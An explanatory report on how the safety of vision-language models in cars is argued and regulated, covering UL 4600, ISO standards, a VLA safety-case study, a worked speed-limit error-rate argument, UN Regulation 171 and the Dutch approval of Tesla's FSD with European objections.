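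UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but sets no pass mark for the car's performance. An independent assessor reviews the case. The company must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show after release that a claim in the case was wrong.

### Where a general-purpose VLM fits badly

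A carmaker that trains its own classifier can count the 30 signs in its training data, but one that buys a general-purpose VLM usually can't, because the supplier trained it on a huge collection of web images and doesn't publish the list. The carmaker can document the data it used for any further training, but it can't show that the original data included muddy signs or excluded the test images. Using private test images helps with the possible overlap, but the carmaker has to rely more heavily on test results to make up for not knowing whether the original data covered muddy signs.

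Open-ended output is easier to deal with. If software allows only a number from a fixed list, a unit and a status, engineers can fully specify which outputs the VLM may pass on, though not which output is right for each image.

A supplier can change a model on its servers over time without changing the model's name, so a carmaker needs a fixed copy in the car. The safety evidence may also depend on other models. If engineers used a commercial VLM to label or grade the test images and its supplier later withdraws it, nobody can repeat that part of the test.

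Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of today's ISO 21448, give little concrete guidance on how to verify and validate driving functions built on VLMs. This criticism is fair, since an engineer can follow ISO 21448 closely and still not know how many rewordings of a prompt to test. The researchers conclude that these functions therefore fall outside the existing standards, which is too strong, because both standards apply to a car's electronics whatever kind of software is inside.

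ISO/PAS 8800 addresses part of the complaint, especially on data. But its approach works best when the carmaker controls the data and the training, and a carmaker that buys a finished VLM controls neither. The Gothenburg test procedure could fill some of the gap as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

### A safety case for a VLA

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives from camera images and can follow instructions in words. It focuses mainly on passengers who tell the car to do something dangerous, such as reversing towards a pedestrian.

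The researchers began with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It lists five functions, including processing camera information properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as intersections, overtaking, speeding up and reversing. For each situation, the researchers worked out what would happen if a function failed and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They set a safety goal for each of the most serious hazards.

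A normal HARA covers only hazards. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction. Without these, a car that refused every instruction would count as perfectly safe in the analysis, even though it might stay put when a passenger asked it to move out of the way.

They then drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that safety engineers use widely. It has four main elements:

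| Element | What it contains | Example from SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | It runs in the CARLA driving simulator and uses a camera |
| Strategy | How the claim splits into smaller ones | Argue over what the system has to do |
| Solution | Evidence for a claim at the bottom | Taken from the system's documentation and outputs |

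Two of the smaller goals are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The researchers turned each goal into a reusable pattern, with blanks that engineers fill in for another system. Both patterns split the goal by driving situation, because an instruction such as "speed up" can be safe on a slip road but dangerous in front of a school.

These patterns depend on perception. Suppose a passenger says "drive at 80" on a street with a speed limit of 30. A car that has read the sign correctly can reject the instruction, but if it has misread the sign as 80, it accepts. The argument about instructions therefore depends on the argument, made in a separate branch of the safety case, that the car processes its camera images properly.

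Yu and colleagues leave four topics for later work: ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicting perceptions, uncertainty, and explanations of what the car does. A misread sign would enter the safety argument under the first three. They also plan to try the method on other VLAs and other kinds of traffic. Even a complete case would support only the claim that SimLingo is safe in a simulator.

### An argument about speed limits

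One example is a driverless taxi that works in one town and on the surrounding roads. A VLM reads the signs, and the car compares the result with a map and uses simple rules to choose which speed limit to adopt. The claim is that the car does not adopt a dangerously high limit within its ODD.

Each part of that sentence needs a definition that an assessor can test. "Adopt" means the speed controller uses the limit. "Dangerously high" could mean at least 20 km/h too high on a road where people may step out, a threshold taken from injury data. "Does not" can't mean never, so the claim also needs a rate. In the earlier example, misreading 1 in 10,000 of the 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h used up the injury budget for all hazards combined. If speed-limit errors get a tenth of that budget, the target rate is 1 in 100,000.

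A car can pass a 30 sign and end up with a dangerously high limit because the VLM reads the number as too high, because it misses the sign and the car keeps the old limit, or because later software replaces a correct limit. Roughly,

rate = (a + m) × q + d,

where a is the share of signs the VLM reads as dangerously high, m is the share it misses, q is the share of these errors that the map and the rules fail to correct, and d is the share of signs after which later software introduces the error. Suppose a is 1 in 10,000, m is 1 in 500, q is 1 in 300 and d is 2 in a million. Then

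rate = (0.0001 + 0.002) / 300 + 0.000002 = 0.000009,

or 9 in a million, which just meets the target.

Missed signs account for most of this total. If engineers made misreadings ten times rarer and changed nothing else, the total would fall by only about 3%. Reducing missed signs or improving the map could lower it much more.

The calculation also shows a problem at road works, where q may be close to 1 because maps often lack temporary limits. If one 30 sign in 100 stands at road works and the map never helps there, those signs alone add 21 in a million, twice the whole target. The carmaker would have to keep the taxi away from road works, or have it detect them and slow down whether or not it has read a sign.

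Safety engineers call a doubt that would overturn a claim a defeater. Writing the defeaters next to the evidence makes it harder to overlook them:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The VLM reads at most 1 in 10,000 of the 30 signs as dangerously high | 30,000 independent 30 signs without such an error | The test signs are cleaner than those in the town | Repeat with new signs |
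| It misses at most 1 in 500 | 1,500 signs, none missed | The testers used the VLM to find the signs | Repeat with new signs |
| The map and rules leave at most 1 in 300 errors uncorrected | 900 deliberate errors, all corrected | The VLM fails mostly where the map is out of date | Check where the new model fails |
| Later software doesn't raise a correct limit | A check of every combination of inputs, and replayed drives | The rules themselves misinterpret zone signs | Replay the drives |
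| The car notices when it leaves its ODD | Tests in fog and at road works | Some conditions are invisible to the car | Repeat if the VLM does the noticing |
| Hardware faults don't change the limit | ISO 26262 analysis and fault tests | The larger model overloads the computer | Recheck memory and timing |

Testing the third row requires planted errors, because a VLM that misreads 1 sign in 10,000 produces too few natural ones. Testers can replace the VLM's answer with "80" or "no sign" at 900 places where the limit is 30 and check whether the car still uses 30. The rules treat a planted error the same as a real one. But the places have to resemble those where the VLM fails. If it tends to misread unusual new signs that are also missing from the map, testing on 900 randomly chosen streets will make the map look better than it is.

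No road test can establish the fourth sub-claim at the required rate. Showing that an error happens less than twice in a million signs would require testing about 1.5 million signs without an error. Engineers have to check the program's logic instead, which is feasible because the rules are simple. Someone who knows the traffic law should also check the rules against it, since a program can correctly implement a rule that misstates the law.

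After release, the company can compare the argument with what happens on the road. If 1,000 taxis each pass ten speed-limit signs showing 30 every day, and the argument is right, there should be at most about one dangerously high reading a day. If people review the cases where the VLM and the map disagree and find 35 such readings in a week, the first sub-claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to restrict the cars or find another way to support the main claim.

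A model update invalidates the evidence in the first two rows, but some of the rest still holds. Running the old and new models on the same stored images is an easy first step, because people only need to review the signs on which the answers differ. If both models give the same answer for 29,950 of 30,000 signs, only 50 need review. This finds new errors quickly, but it doesn't replace the test on new signs. Changing the camera or the way images are resized calls for the same tests as changing the model.

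### What UN Regulation 171 requires

An approval authority judges the finished car. For Level 2 systems, the main international rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. The regulation took effect on 22 September 2024 and has since been amended.

It requires evidence from an audit of the manufacturer's documents and processes, from tests on tracks and public roads, and from monitoring after approval. The audit covers misreadings as well as faults, because the manufacturer has to analyse situations in which a fault-free system creates a risk through a "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". The authority also has to simulate a failure in at least one unit. This shows what happens when a camera fails, for example, but not what happens when a VLM misreads a muddy sign,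 because no unit has failed.

Several requirements would be awkward for a carmaker that buys a VLM. It has to make sure that its suppliers manage safety properly, which a company selling a general-purpose model may not want to do. It also has to declare any limit of the system that the car can't detect, such as a VLM reading a muddy 3 as a clean 8, and justify why the system is still safe.

The wording of the duties matters. Where the system "shall" do something, any failure breaks the rules. Where it "shall aim to", the manufacturer may explain the failure and show that the car is still free from unreasonable risk. For speed limits, the duties are mixed:

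| Duty | Wording |
|---|---|
| Determine the limit for the car's current lane | "shall aim to" |
| Display that limit continuously | "shall" |
| Stay within the current maximum speed | "shall" |
| Lower the maximum speed when the system determines a lower limit | "shall" |
| Not let the driver set a default margin above the limit | "shall not" |

A car that takes a 30 limit to be 50, displays 50 and drives at 50 therefore meets the strict duties. It may breach only the duty to determine the right limit, which is worded less strictly. The looser wording makes sense for a system that can't read every sign, but the authority must then decide how many wrong limits are too many.

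Monitoring after approval has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report collisions that cause an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag or similar protection. Once a year they also report the distance driven, how often the system switched itself off, and the share of the distance driven with the driver's set maximum speed above the limit the system had determined. They don't have to report how often that limit was wrong. If the system determines that the limit is 50 on a street where it is 30, and the car drives at 50, the error doesn't show up in any of these figures unless the car crashes. An authority can agree with the manufacturer on additional data to report, and the frequency of wrong limits would be an obvious item to add.

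The manufacturer must tell the authority about every change to the approved type. The authority can accept the change as harmless, order more tests or require a new approval. A software identification number links the car to the version the authority approved. It is hard to tell which changes to a VLM are harmless, because a small retraining run can change how the model reads one sign without changing its average score.

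The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal that would clarify how testers should treat the repeatability of algorithms that don't follow fixed rules, which would include neural networks. A larger revision, the 02 series of amendments, would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that cars could do this on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, and on all roads with the driver's hands on it. A UN working party adopted the draft in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway had reservations because the changes may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

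### The rules for driverless systems

The UN rules of 24 June 2026 cover systems that do all the driving. They come in two forms, a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries, such as the United States, can write into their own law. In July, Connected Automated Driving expected them to enter into force about a month later. Each manufacturer still has to make its safety case, because entry into force doesn't approve any car.

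The safety case is the central requirement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the others as a safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. UN News (2026) reports that auditors examine the management system, which must cover the product's whole life, and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria. The car also needs a device that stores data about its automated driving. This could help an investigator establish which limit the car had adopted before a crash, if the data include it.

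The benchmark is a competent human driver. This is hard to apply to sign reading alone, because a competent driver who misses a sign can often tell from the houses and pavements that 80 is too fast. A car that misreads fewer signs than a person does could still do more harm if it acted on every misreading.

Japan's representative told UN delegates in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed test would suit VLMs badly because developers could train them to pass it. But without a pass mark, the result depends on how well the authority's staff can find flaws in an argument like the one above, such as its failure at road works.

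### What the Dutch authority examined

The Dutch approval of Tesla's Level 2 system on 10 April 2026 shows how this works in practice. Like the system's road tests, the approval is evidence about a complete car, not about VLMs.

The system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which permits new technology that doesn't meet existing rules if it is at least as safe. Such an approval is provisional and applies in one country until the EU decides, though other countries may recognise it. RDW points out that European and American cars run different versions of the software, so American results don't apply directly to European cars.

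RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. RDW staff did over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. They also compared data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe to data from recent Teslas without it.

That is a lot of testing for a driver-assistance system, but it is weaker evidence about rare errors. Even if all 1,000 runs had included a 30 speed-limit sign and the car had adopted the right limit each time, the true error rate could still have been about 1 in 330. RDW's explanation gives no figure for how often the car adopted a wrong limit. After the approval, testers in Brussels saw wrong limits on most of the 30 streets they drove.

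According to ETSC, Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data about the system. The Dutch transport minister explained the approval to parliament the next day, and RDW then published its own explanation. RDW didn't mention the Reuters report, but said it had checked how Tesla collected the data and whether they were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its own data experts had also reviewed Tesla's statistics, and it stressed that it had not relied on the manufacturer's information alone.

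This explanation is a reasonable answer to the charge that RDW took Tesla's word. It doesn't settle whether the data were misleading, because it includes neither the figures nor the analysis. Even accurate data can give a misleading comparison if drivers use the system mainly on easy roads.

RDW's conclusion about the system also changed slightly, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June. Both times it cited strict driver monitoring as the reason. An attentive driver can prevent crashes, but watching the driver's eyes doesn't correct a wrong speed limit on the screen.

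By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands, or about 600 km per car, "without any relevant incidents". At roughly five deaths per billion km, a typical rate for western Europe, ordinary driving would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so one would expect no deaths even if the system were no safer. The record is more informative about minor crashes, but only if "relevant" includes them, and RDW doesn't define the word. RDW has at least increased the frequency of Tesla's reports from yearly to monthly.

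### The objections and the EU vote

The most persistent critic is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads. In a letter for transport ministers, ETSC says RDW's statement that the system benefits road safety should be backed by independent evidence that it improves safety and doesn't create new risks. ETSC found no public evidence for either. It adds that research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

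Article 39 requires only equivalent safety, so RDW could fairly argue that it had no legal duty to show an improvement. But RDW itself claimed a "positive contribution to road safety". In a separate letter to the authority, ETSC objects that the system's functions appear to go beyond even the planned 02 series.

ETSC's most specific objection is to the function that lets drivers exceed the recognised speed limit by a margin. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called for the EU to reject this function and another that adapts to surrounding traffic.

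The Dutch approval exempts the system from a number of UN requirements but not, according to ETSC, from the ban on a default margin (Mannes, *Un groupe de sécurité exhorte l'UE à rejeter le système FSD*, Reuters). Regulation 171 supports ETSC on the original 50% margin. The later version, which caps the margin at 10% and resets it to zero at each start, is less clear, since Tesla could argue that a margin the driver has to choose on every trip is no longer a default.

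EU countries may settle the matter on 15 December 2026, when their representatives meet in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The agenda allows 30 minutes for the system, "with possible vote", according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population:

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of population |
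|---|---|---|
| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| Those and Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| Those, Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

A country that allows the system at home doesn't have to vote for EU approval. Germany supports approval. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag found no public French position. Sweden's representative on the committee was still assessing the matter, according to Just Auto.

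The vote may also be delayed. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) cites a European Commission letter stating that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary. If the countries reject the draft, the existing national approvals end after six months.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the same car can drive down a street and compare the displayed limit with the sign, as the Belgian testers did. Anyone can also read Regulation 171 and compare it with the car's settings. Most of the other evidence is out of reach:

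| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the car show the right limit on this street? | Anyone who drives there |
| How often is the limit wrong across all cars? | Tesla, if it compares its logs with the legal limits |
| Did the safety comparison treat both groups of cars fairly? | Tesla and RDW |
| What did the authority retest after an update? | Tesla and RDW |
| Did a wrong limit contribute to a crash? | Whoever has the car's data |

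RDW explains that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it, which limits what it can publish. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the full file could help competitors or attackers.

Europe also lacks an independent investigator that publishes its findings on crashes involving assisted driving, as ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out. The United States has one, the National Transportation Safety Board.

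An authority could publish much more about speed limits without revealing how the software works. For each limit, it could give the number of signs tested, how many the car missed, how many the car read as a higher limit, and the software version tested. An outsider could then calculate an upper bound on the error rate and repeat part of the test after the next update.
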